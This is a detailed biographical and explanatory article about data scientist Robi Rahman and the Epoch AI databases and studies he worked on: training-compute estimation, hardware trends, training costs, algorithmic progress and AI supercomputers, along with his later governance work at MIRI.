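# Robi Rahman: data scientist at Epoch AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

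## Career and the organisations he has worked for

Robi Rahman is a data scientist who works on AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He is on its technical governance team, and by August 2026 his MIRI staff biography gave his title as senior data scientist. He came to MIRI from Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers statistics on AI. There he helped build public databases of AI models, chips and computing clusters, and co-wrote studies of what AI training costs and how fast it improves. He has also contributed to the AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford University.

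### Harvard and the AI Index

Rahman has a master's degree in data science from Harvard University. None of his professional biographies gives the year.

By April 2023 he was working on the AI Index, which is housed at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lists him as an affiliated researcher, with "Data Scientist" beside his name and no employer, and as a contributor to the chapters on research and development and on technical performance.

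The Index has come out nearly every year since 2017. A steering committee of academics and people from industry oversees it, and it is meant for policymakers, journalists, executives and the general public, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index*. Each edition has several hundred pages of figures on research papers, benchmark scores, investment, legislation and public opinion. Much of the data comes from outside organisations, which for the 2023 edition included GitHub, LinkedIn, McKinsey and a research centre at Georgetown University. Turning this material into counts that readers can compare from year to year is ordinary work for a data scientist, but the credits do not show which parts of it Rahman did. One finding in the research and development chapter was that industry produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022, while academia produced three.

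### Epoch AI

Epoch AI hired Rahman in 2023, along with several data contractors, to enlarge its data work, but its *2023 Impact Report* doesn't give the month. He was probably there by 21 September, the date of an Epoch job advertisement among the posts on his Effective Altruism Forum page, *Robi Rahman*. He was certainly there by 25 October, when *Announcing Epoch's newly expanded Parameters, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (Rahman, Sevilla Molina and colleagues, 2023) presented an enlarged database of AI models, with his name listed first. So he may have started at Epoch before or after the April report from Stanford.

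Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who recorded facts about hundreds of machine learning models. They thought the field ran on "hype and vibes" and needed better evidence, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. The success of their 2022 paper on the computation used to train AI led them to set up an organisation, with a founding team of seven and Jaime Sevilla as director. At its launch, they wanted to clarify when and how "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on society as large as that of the industrial revolution. They planned to collect data on the previous two decades of machine learning and to build forecasting models with methods from statistics and economics. The forecasts would use the data, and work on the forecasts would show which trends most needed measuring. Rahman joined to work on the data.

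Much of Rahman's published work, including the 2022 paper, is about training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. Training takes many of them because a computer must repeatedly calculate adjustments to the model's internal numbers, called parameters. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s. A chip that ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a whole day would perform about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

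Developers train large models on AI accelerators, chips that suit the arithmetic of machine learning. The main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). On LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety, someone had put the training compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Rahman replied that the right figure was 6 × 10²², and that the other person had confused TPU chips with TPU boards. A board carries several chips, so the mistake made the total more than three times too large. A single chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need nearly two years to perform the corrected amount of computation.

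Training compute became a standard measure of AI progress for two reasons. A model's performance depends closely on its training compute, data and parameters, as Epoch AI explained when it announced the enlarged database, and compute is a single number that people can compare across very different models. Training compute grew by a factor of nearly 100 million between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and GPT-4 in 2023.

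Epoch AI singles out notable models by set criteria, such as advancing the state of the art or being highly cited. Its *Epoch Database Guide* describes the collection more loosely, as "historically significant or cutting-edge" systems.

Facts about these models are scattered across technical papers, company announcements and hardware specifications, so an institute like this one needs data staff. When Epoch AI advertised for a research analyst, the duties were to read machine learning papers, extract the key figures, keep the datasets clean and ask researchers what data their projects required. Epoch AI's *Data Scientist*, a notice for part-time contractors at $30 to $40 an hour, also lists tracking the benchmark scores that developers report and compiling details of technical infrastructure. Rahman's own job was broader than either notice. According to MIRI's biography, he built the databases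 of hardware, GPU clusters and models, and also investigated costs, algorithms and how developers make the models.

In 2023 Epoch AI advised the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which discussed Epoch's research in a paper on the risks of frontier AI. When a White House executive order set reporting requirements for AI models that year, Epoch checked its records of models trained on biological data and found one protein model over the reporting threshold.

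Epoch also arranged a sponsored collaboration with the AI Index. The following year's edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), lists Rahman as an affiliated researcher of the Index, as a contributor to the research and development chapter and, with his colleague Ben Cottier, as a supplier of Epoch's data. According to the report, industry produced 51 notable models in 2023, academia produced 15, and the two produced 21 in collaboration.

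His part in the Index seems to have ended since, although MIRI still describes him as a contributor. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) names Jean-Stanislas Denain as the contact at Epoch and does not list Rahman among the contributors. Stanford HAI still uses Epoch's dataset of notable models as the basis for the report's section on where frontier AI comes from. Outside record-keepers also have more work to do than they used to, because the developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes.

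### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Rahman moved to MIRI between April 2024, when his LessWrong profile still listed him as a data scientist at Epoch, and 16 December 2025, when he signed an announcement from MIRI's technical governance team. The exact dates he left Epoch and joined MIRI are not public.

The announcement was for an eight-week research fellowship in 2026, with a stipend of $1,200 a week. Fellows would pick a project from the team's list or design their own, and the team hoped to hire some of them full-time. The LessWrong version lists four authors, with Rahman last (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025, in *Announcing*). MIRI's website has the same text but lists only two authors (Brewer and Barnett, 2025, in *Announcing*). Rahman's name on the LessWrong post is decent evidence that he was working with the team by December 2025, but it doesn't show how long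 he had been there.

His exact title is also slightly unclear. MIRI's governance team website listed him as "Data Scientist" in May 2026, and MIRI's main website listed him as "Senior Data Scientist" in August. He may have been promoted in between, or the team's page may have been out of date. In November, LessWrong still listed him as "Data scientist at MIRI".

MIRI has warned for more than two decades that AI smarter than humans could wipe out humanity. For most of that time it worked on technical alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Since summer 2023 it has concentrated on communication and AI governance instead, according to its job notice *Technical Governance Researcher*. Lisa Thiergart founded the technical governance team in February 2024 but no longer leads it. The researchers MIRI lists include Aaron Scher, who works on ways to verify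 international agreements about AI; Peter Barnett, a physicist by training who studies how far regulators can rely on tests of AI systems; and David Abecassis, former lead designer of the video game Teamfight Tactics. The team had six new papers ready for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

MIRI (2025) explained the purpose of this research in its fundraising appeal, which described a governance strategy with two main parts. The first is to work out, "from high-level plans to granular details", how to halt the development of superintelligence. The second is to engage the policymakers and think tanks who might act on the findings.

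Rahman probably supplies estimates that such a programme needs, though this is an inference from MIRI's one-line description of his job, which is to track "the inputs and development of advanced AI systems". Training a leading model takes a great many accelerators, so anyone who proposes to stop or limit that training has to know roughly how many accelerators exist and who holds them. They also have to estimate how much training compute a dangerous model would take, and keep revising that estimate, since better methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute.

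Rahman's move from Epoch AI to MIRI affects how his work is used more than how he does it. Epoch commits itself to studying facts "without an agenda" and to being useful to readers whatever their politics, while MIRI campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development. The data he gathered at Epoch are no less reliable because of the move, and Epoch publishes its databases for others to check. But readers who see his name on a policy argument from 2026 should know his employer's position.

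### Community roles

Rahman has for years been active in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He writes on the movement's forum that he has been a member of the Giving What We Can pledge since 2017. Members promise a share of their income, usually at least a tenth, to charities they judge effective. He was social chair of Harvard Effective Altruism and a facilitator for the Arete Fellowship, an introductory discussion course. He also founded the Washington, DC, meetup for readers of Slate Star Codex, the blog that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander later continued as Astral Codex Ten. He does not give dates for these roles.

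In 2023 he was also involved in EAGxNYC, the movement's first EAGx conference in New York, held that August. His forum page lists its call for applications and its retrospective, both posted under the name of Arthur Malone, and Rahman himself posted a meetup for Astral Codex Ten readers on the same weekend. In a forum comment, very likely about this event, he explained the admissions numbers to an applicant. The conference could hold around 500 people, he wrote, and the organisers had admitted 404. Usually 95% of those accepted register, and 95% of those who register turn up, so he expected about 365 of the 404 to come. To fill the remaining 135 places, the organisers would need to admit another 150 people.

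## The databases of AI models and chips

Epoch AI's database of AI models is a table with one row per model. The columns hold the model's name, developer and publication date, details of its training, and notes on where the figures came from. In late November 2026 the table had 3,731 rows, according to Epoch AI's *Records*, which documents each column. Of those models, 1,128, or about 30%, count as notable. Epoch's staff came across many of the others while studying algorithmic progress, AI for biology and other subjects.

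Many of the cells are empty. Epoch has a parameter count for 64% of the models and a training compute figure for 38%. It has the most direct measure of hardware utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that went into training the model, for 2%.

When Rahman announced the enlarged database in October 2023, it covered over 700 notable models. Epoch AI reported that its staff had added or edited data for more than 400 systems, and that in the previous six months they had added 240 language models and 170 compute estimates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a study Rahman co-wrote, drew on 796 notable models. Of these, 276 had a compute estimate and a publication date between October 2015 and the end of 2023.

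The notable subset has therefore grown by about 40% since that study. The earlier figure of 700 counts only notable models, while the figure of over 3,700 counts all models, so the two don't show that the database grew fivefold. They are easy to confuse because Epoch's documentation covered only the notable models until July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

### Which models count as notable

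To enter the database at all, a model needs reliable documentation, has to learn from data, and must have gone through actual training. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out what makes it notable as well. Any one of these is enough:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher;
- more than a million monthly users;
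- the best performance of its time on a task of real interest;
- historical significance.

Epoch's staff can also admit a model that they judge equally notable on other grounds.

Deciding whether a model was the best of its time takes the most judgement. Epoch usually relies on a top score on a recognised benchmark, which is a test that has at least 100 citations, ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. It made an exception for GraphCast, a weather forecasting model, because its developers had compared it with rival systems on a weather database. Epoch includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, for its historical significance, but leaves out a theoretical work on such machines because it reported no trained model.

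These rules have changed. In Rahman and his colleague David Owen's 2023 guide, 1,000 citations were enough to qualify and training cost was not a criterion. Epoch AI still gives the 1,000 figure on the database's main page. It also defines "frontier" models inconsistently, as the top five by training compute at the time of release on some pages and the top ten on others. Anyone relying on these labels would do better to download the data and apply their own cut-off.

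Epoch also keeps adding older models, so the count for a past year can rise long afterwards. Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index lists 87 notable models for 2023 from industry, academia and their collaborations. The 2026 edition lists 119 for the same year.

### How Epoch checks entries

The 2023 guide names Rahman as database manager. Outsiders submitted entries through a public form, and new entries were labelled "Unverified" until he had reviewed them. The guide's checklist for reviewers is mostly about plausibility, such as whether a model is much larger than its peers or uses far more compute than others from the same year. Reviewers did not have to redo all the work, though Epoch AI advised them to check a new contributor's entries thoroughly. If someone found a mistake that nobody could correct, staff marked the entry "Wrong", which removed it from the public view of notable systems. Contributors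 also had to write their calculations in a notes column, so readers can check them.

Each entry has a confidence label as well. At first the labels were only verbal descriptions, but in June 2024 Epoch defined them as 90% confidence intervals. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the ranges:

- "Confident": the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the recorded one.
- "Likely": within a factor of 10.
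- "Speculative": within a factor of about 31.

These are wide. A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP is compatible with anything from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶.

The label describes the most uncertain of three figures (training compute, parameters and dataset size) and ignores any that are blank. A model with only a published parameter count can therefore be labeled "Confident", so 95% of the models can have a confidence status even though only 38% have a compute figure.

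### Two ways to estimate training compute

Some developers report their training compute, and Epoch copies the number. For the rest it mainly uses one of two methods.

The first is to count the arithmetic. A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, another 4 FLOP. So:

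training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer trains on the same text more than once, each pass adds to the token count. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters go into the formula.

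The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is included because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. In large training runs, utilisation is typically 30% to 50%.

In its notes on Llama 2-70B, an older Meta model, Epoch uses both methods. Meta used 1,720,320 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, this comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting the arithmetic for 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The two estimates are close partly because of the assumed 40%. At 30% the hardware estimate would be 5.8 × 10²³, and at 50% it would be 9.7 × 10²³. Because the hardware estimate depends on this assumption, Epoch prefers to count the arithmetic when it can.

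Misreading the hardware can distort a compute estimate more than a wrong guess about utilisation usually does. Rahman corrected one such error on LessWrong, in an estimate of AlphaStar's training compute. The estimate came from a post called *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, which argued that the rapid growth in training compute had stopped in about 2018. DeepMind had trained 12 agents for 44 days, using 32 third-generation TPUs for each agent. The post took "TPU" to mean a whole board, with a peak speed of 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, assumed 33% utilisation and got 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

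But the TPUs were single chips, which Epoch AI lists at 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. With that speed, and everything else unchanged, the total is 5.8 × 10²², which rounds to Rahman's figure of 6 × 10²².

An even earlier estimate on LessWrong was 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 40 times Rahman's figure. It assumed that 600 agents had each trained for 14 days. The post's author thought that the 14 days covered the whole set of agents, and that many of them trained for only part of that time. The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error in one changes the answer by the same factor.

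### The hardware database

The second method uses each chip's peak speed, which Epoch records in a separate hardware database. The database began with over 100 AI accelerators and now has more than 180. Epoch AI says it includes chips that have been used to train a notable model or that a major cloud company rents out for machine learning, but not ordinary computer processors (CPUs). Most of the figures come from manufacturers' datasheets, and some of the prices come from news coverage and price archives.

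Each chip has several peak speeds, because it can do arithmetic with numbers of different precision. A 16-bit number is less precise than a 32-bit one, but chips can usually process it faster. Many newer chips also have tensor cores, specialised circuits that multiply the large grids of numbers used in machine learning much faster than the chip's general-purpose circuits can.

Rahman wrote three short analyses of this data in 2024. He found that performance in 16-bit arithmetic had grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Energy efficiency had grown by 40% a year (Epoch AI, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, 2024). The most efficient chip was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt, ahead of Nvidia's H100 at 1.4 × 10¹². Performance per dollar had improved by about 30% a year, a figure Epoch AI also gave when it launched the hardware database.

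Yearly growth rates like these normally come from plotting the logarithm of each chip's performance against its release date and fitting a straight line to the points. If the natural logarithm rises by *b* each year, performance grows by a factor of *e*ᵇ a year and doubles every 0.693/*b* years. Growth of 36% a year corresponds to *b* = 0.307 and a doubling every 2.3 years.

The estimated growth rate of chip performance depends heavily on whether tensor cores are counted. In Epoch's table, peak 16-bit speed without tensor cores rose from 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for Nvidia's P100 (April 2016) to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the SXM5 version of its H100 (September 2022), or about 35% a year. With its tensor cores, the H100 reaches 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which raises the growth rate to 84% a year. Rahman's figure of 36% is close to the lower rate, and his analysis treats tensor cores as an additional improvement.

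Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put the growth in 16-bit performance at 43% a year, compared with Rahman's 36%. Its other two figures, 40% for energy efficiency and 30% for price, match Rahman's, so all three probably came from Epoch. My best explanation for the difference is that the Index used an earlier fit that Epoch later revised as it added chips to its data.

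That is a guess, since Epoch's page gives the 36% without a revision history. Over ten years, growth of 36% a year multiplies performance by about 22, while growth of 43% a year multiplies it by about 36.

The Index also slightly misstates the price trend as costs "dropping 30% per year". Epoch found that a dollar buys 30% more performance each year, which means the cost of a given amount of performance falls by about 23%.

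### Newer figures on performance per dollar

In 2026 Epoch AI published a higher estimate of growth in performance per dollar, 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, it added up the performance of all the chips sold and divided it by the total spent on them. It then fitted a line to the logarithms of the 12 quarterly values. To get the interval, it repeated the fit many times on random redraws of the data.

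The 30% and 49% figures come from analyses that measure different things, so the rise between them does not show that progress has sped up. For the older analysis, Epoch AI compared leading chips at release and priced each at an eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU server. The newer one covers whatever chips customers bought and uses the price of the chip or its card alone. Its performance measure also differs, multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did some nine years earlier. That is nearly 50% a year, so the higher rate may be due more to the method than to the recent period.

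The 49% is an average. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The average is a weak basis for a forecast because it covers just 12 quarters and one big change of generation. Epoch also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

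Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, and only a small part comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5 times a year and training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, so the two sets of figures roughly agree.

### What the data cannot show

Epoch chooses its notable models by hand, so the list is not complete. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used it to forecast how many models would pass various levels of training compute, and warned that its median estimates were probably too low. The undercount is worst for models well below the frontier, which seldom meet the criteria for notability. Coverage is also uneven across subjects and periods. In June 2026 the full database had 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards, but only 215 models of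 any kind from before 2010.

The hardware database lists chip types with their peak speeds from datasheets, which are a poor guide to how fast a chip runs on a particular job. It does not show how many chips each owner has. Epoch AI estimates ownership in a separate dataset of AI chip owners and covers individual large clusters in its dataset of AI supercomputers.

Secrecy is the more serious problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several of the largest recent models without disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. Researchers can't calculate training compute by counting arithmetic operations without the numbers of parameters and tokens, or by the hardware method without the training time and number of chips. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this probably reflects which developers still report them. Stanford HAI warns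 that, for the same reason, recent comparisons of training compute between American and Chinese models are not fully reliable.

Epoch can still make an estimate in such cases, but a much weaker one. Its figure for GPT-4, which it describes as speculative, relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Epoch can also work backwards from benchmark scores. It collects models whose compute and scores are both known, fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, and reads off the compute that matches the score of the model whose compute is undisclosed. But a developer with better training methods can reach the same score with less compute, so the estimate may be too high. Epoch tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. It also tells researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how scores depend on compute, since the reasoning would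 be circular.

Errors of this size matter when a law applies only above a certain compute threshold. They also make it hard to know how much compute the largest training runs use. In a summary from July 2026 or later, Epoch AI listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Other numbers in that summary are out of date, so this one may be too. But if training compute has kept growing fivefold each year, someone has probably trained a larger model since and not published enough for Epoch to tell.

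## Studies of training cost, algorithms and supercomputers

In 2024 and 2025 Rahman co-authored three papers that estimate how fast the cost of training AI models rises, how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance, and how fast AI supercomputers grow. He is second of six authors on the cost paper, fifth of nine on the algorithms paper and third of four on the supercomputer paper. Author order is a weak guide to who did what, but the supercomputer paper lists him as the contact for its dataset.

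### What a training run costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* covers 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. To estimate their training costs, lead author Ben Cottier, Rahman and their colleagues collected 142 hardware prices from 2015 to 2023 (52 purchase prices and 90 cloud rental rates).

A developer still owns its chips when a training run ends, so charging their whole purchase price to one model would overstate the model's cost. Amortised cost counts only the value the chips lose during the run. The team assumed that chips lose value because newer ones do more per dollar. At the rate they used, a chip is worth about 72% of its price after one year and 52% after two.

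Suppose a developer buys 1,000 chips at $30,000 each, with servers and networking included, and starts a 90-day training run a year later:

1. The purchase costs $30 million.
2. By the start of the run the chips are worth 72% of that, or $21.7 million.
3. They are now losing value at a rate of about 32% a year. (Over a full year the loss comes to 28%, since the rate applies to a shrinking value.)
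4. The run takes 90 of the year's 365 days, so its amortised cost is $21.7 million × 0.32 × 90/365, or about $1.7 million.

Electricity is extra. The gap between purchase price and amortised cost is similar for real models. The hardware for GPT-4 cost roughly $800 million to buy, but the amortised cost of the training run, including energy, was about $40 million. The purchase price matters to new entrants because they need the money before they can train anything.

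By this method, the cost of training frontier models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. On average, AI accelerators made up 44% of the cost, other server components 29%, networking between servers 17% and energy 9%. The growth rate is more dependable than the cost of any one model, because estimates based on cloud rental prices showed nearly the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year, but were about twice as high for individual models.

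Even the trend depends partly on estimates of what Google's TPUs cost, because Google doesn't sell them. Without the models trained on TPUs, costs grew by a factor of about 3 a year. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months for the largest AI models*, also gave a faster rate than the trend, a factor of about 2.8 a year.

### The spending outside the final run

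These figures cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers also pay for trial runs, failed runs and models they never release, so the final run may be a small part of what a model costs to develop.

The paper gives a separate estimate of development costs for four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. The team assumed that developing each model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, and added the pay of research staff. On these assumptions, hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, staff 29% to 49%, and energy only 2% to 6%. The amortised hardware cost of GPT-4 came to $90 million. The staff figures are uncertain because the team had to guess how much time each listed contributor had spent on the model. For most of the models, they assumed between 5% and 80% of a full-time job.

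Newer evidence suggests that a factor of 1.2 to 4 was too low, at least for recent models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Total research compute spending was therefore about 10 times the cost of the final runs at OpenAI, 4 times at MiniMax and 8 times at Z.ai.

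The comparison isn't exact, because company totals include basic research and other work that isn't tied to any single model. The totals are also in dollars, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the ratio in FLOP would be lower. Still, OpenAI's ratio is far outside the paper's range. The team based that range on GPT-3, OPT-175B, the open model BLOOM and Meta's general infrastructure, so it may have been right for its time. If experiments have taken a growing share since then, the cost of developing a model has risen faster than 2.4 times a year.

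The paper also forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027, based on growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023. This was probably too cautious. At the 3.5 times a year that Epoch AI now estimates, the cost would have passed $1 billion in late 2025. However, the newer rate describes frontier language models, while the paper's 41 models included other kinds, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. Growth is also uneven. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

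Developers can afford billion-dollar runs. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. These are company totals, so they don't show what any single run cost.

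### How fast methods improve

Developers also find ways to get more from the same compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how fast this happened between 2012 and 2023. They collected results for more than 400 language models on two standard English text datasets, WikiText and Penn Treebank, and had enough information to use about 231 of them. Each result gives a loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

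They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates loss to the size of a model and its training data:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, which researchers find by fitting the equation to results from real models. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Ho and colleagues left E out of their main version because they could not estimate it well from their data.

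This equation does not account for better methods, so the team let each parameter and each token count for more as time passes. A model that comes out t years after a reference date performs as if it had N × e^(gt) parameters and D × e^(ht) tokens, where g and h are growth rates that the fit also estimates. Differences in loss between models of different sizes from the same year are evidence about scale, while differences between models from different years with the same size and amount of data are evidence about methods. Newer models are usually larger too, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

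Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the compute needed to reach a given loss falls at the combined rate g + h and halves every 0.693/(g + h) years. The median estimate of this halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the median rate, methods became 2.7 times as efficient each year. A loss that initially took 10²¹ FLOP to reach would take half as much compute after 8.4 months and a tenth as much after about 28 months.

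If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient. The compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold over the same period, so scale contributed more than methods did. In a separate calculation using the fitted equation, scale accounted for 60% to 95% of the performance gains.

Ho and colleagues did not observe a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, in their data. They also warned that some innovations may work well only in large models, in which case a single yearly rate would be misleading.

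### Do the gains depend on scale?

Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), suggest that this warning was well founded. Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote both papers.

The team trained small language models with and without particular improvements and compared how much compute they needed. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The team then compared a modern transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

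Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the scale of 2023 training runs, about 10²² FLOP, and got a total gain of about 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, a better division of compute between parameters and data for 3.7, and everything else they counted for 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20 times, less than the improvement in chips over a decade.

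Their total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The larger problem is that, if they are right, the halving time of 8.4 months would describe developers who kept increasing their compute, and a researcher with a small, fixed budget would have gained far less over the same years. The rate also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at about a factor of two, so it shows no improvement relative to them.

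These experiments also have a serious weakness, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the 2023 figure depends on the curves holding for another five orders of magnitude. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also narrow the gap, and the team did not test improvements in training data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large models, but suggests that researchers developed methods for large models because compute was growing. Had compute been scarce, they might have found methods that work well in small ones. A limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress a great deal if good methods simply need scale, but less if researchers can redirect their efforts.

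### Later estimates of algorithmic progress

Anson Ho, joint first author of the 2024 paper, has since reassessed it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With updated data, the central estimate is still about 3 times a year, but the 95% interval has widened from about 1.8 to 6.3 times a year to 1.5 to 64. Ho also describes a criticism by Parker Whitfill as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill pointed out that the fitted equation treats all developers' methods as equally good at any given date. Since they aren't, true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

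His own best guess has nevertheless risen to 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Unlike the 2024 paper's estimate, it includes post-training, the further training that turns a basic language model into a usable assistant or a reasoning model. Ho thinks better data may account for much of the gain. The 2024 method could not distinguish better data from better use of data, so "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for part of what it measured.

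Other recent estimates use scores on capability tests in place of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale and, among other methods, looks for later models that reach an earlier model's level with less compute. Its main estimate is a sixfold improvement in efficiency a year. A similar analysis by Rahman's MIRI colleague Aaron Scher, published by MIRI as *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, gave 16-fold to 60-fold. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mostly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute for the performance they got. Later models could easily be more efficient than these two. That is a good reason not to treat 60-fold as the pace at which the best methods improve, though other developers may catch up at that rate.

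### The supercomputer dataset

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied the machines that make large training runs possible. They included clusters that had AI accelerators on a single campus and at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. They searched the web automatically for candidates over successive 12-day periods, used GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked each system by hand. This gave 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025.

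They estimated growth from the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating. The top-ranked system in March 2025 was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

| | Growth per year (90% interval) | Colossus, March 2025 | If trends continue to June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.5× (2.4–2.7) | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 2 × 10²² FLOP/s |
| Number of chips | 1.6× (1.5–1.8) | 200,000 | 2 million |
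| Power | 2.0× (1.6–2.2) | 300 MW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× (1.8–2.1) | $7 billion | $200 billion |

Pilz and colleagues think 90% of their cost estimates are within a factor of three of the true cost. They estimated that Frontier, a US government machine, cost $600 million, while Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* gave $200 million a few months later.

Hardware cost grew more slowly here than the 2.4 times a year in the cost paper. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference partly to rising staff costs, but that can't be right, since the 2.4 figure excludes staff. Their other explanation, that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, is enough by itself, because longer runs use up more of their chips' value. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit that frontier models would reach around 2027 on current trends.

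Companies owned less than 40% of the performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% in March 2025 and China about 15%. The American systems had nearly 5 times the performance of the Chinese ones in 16-bit FLOP/s, and nearly 8 times in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them. The H100 figures use each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, which probably favours the newer chips in American clusters.

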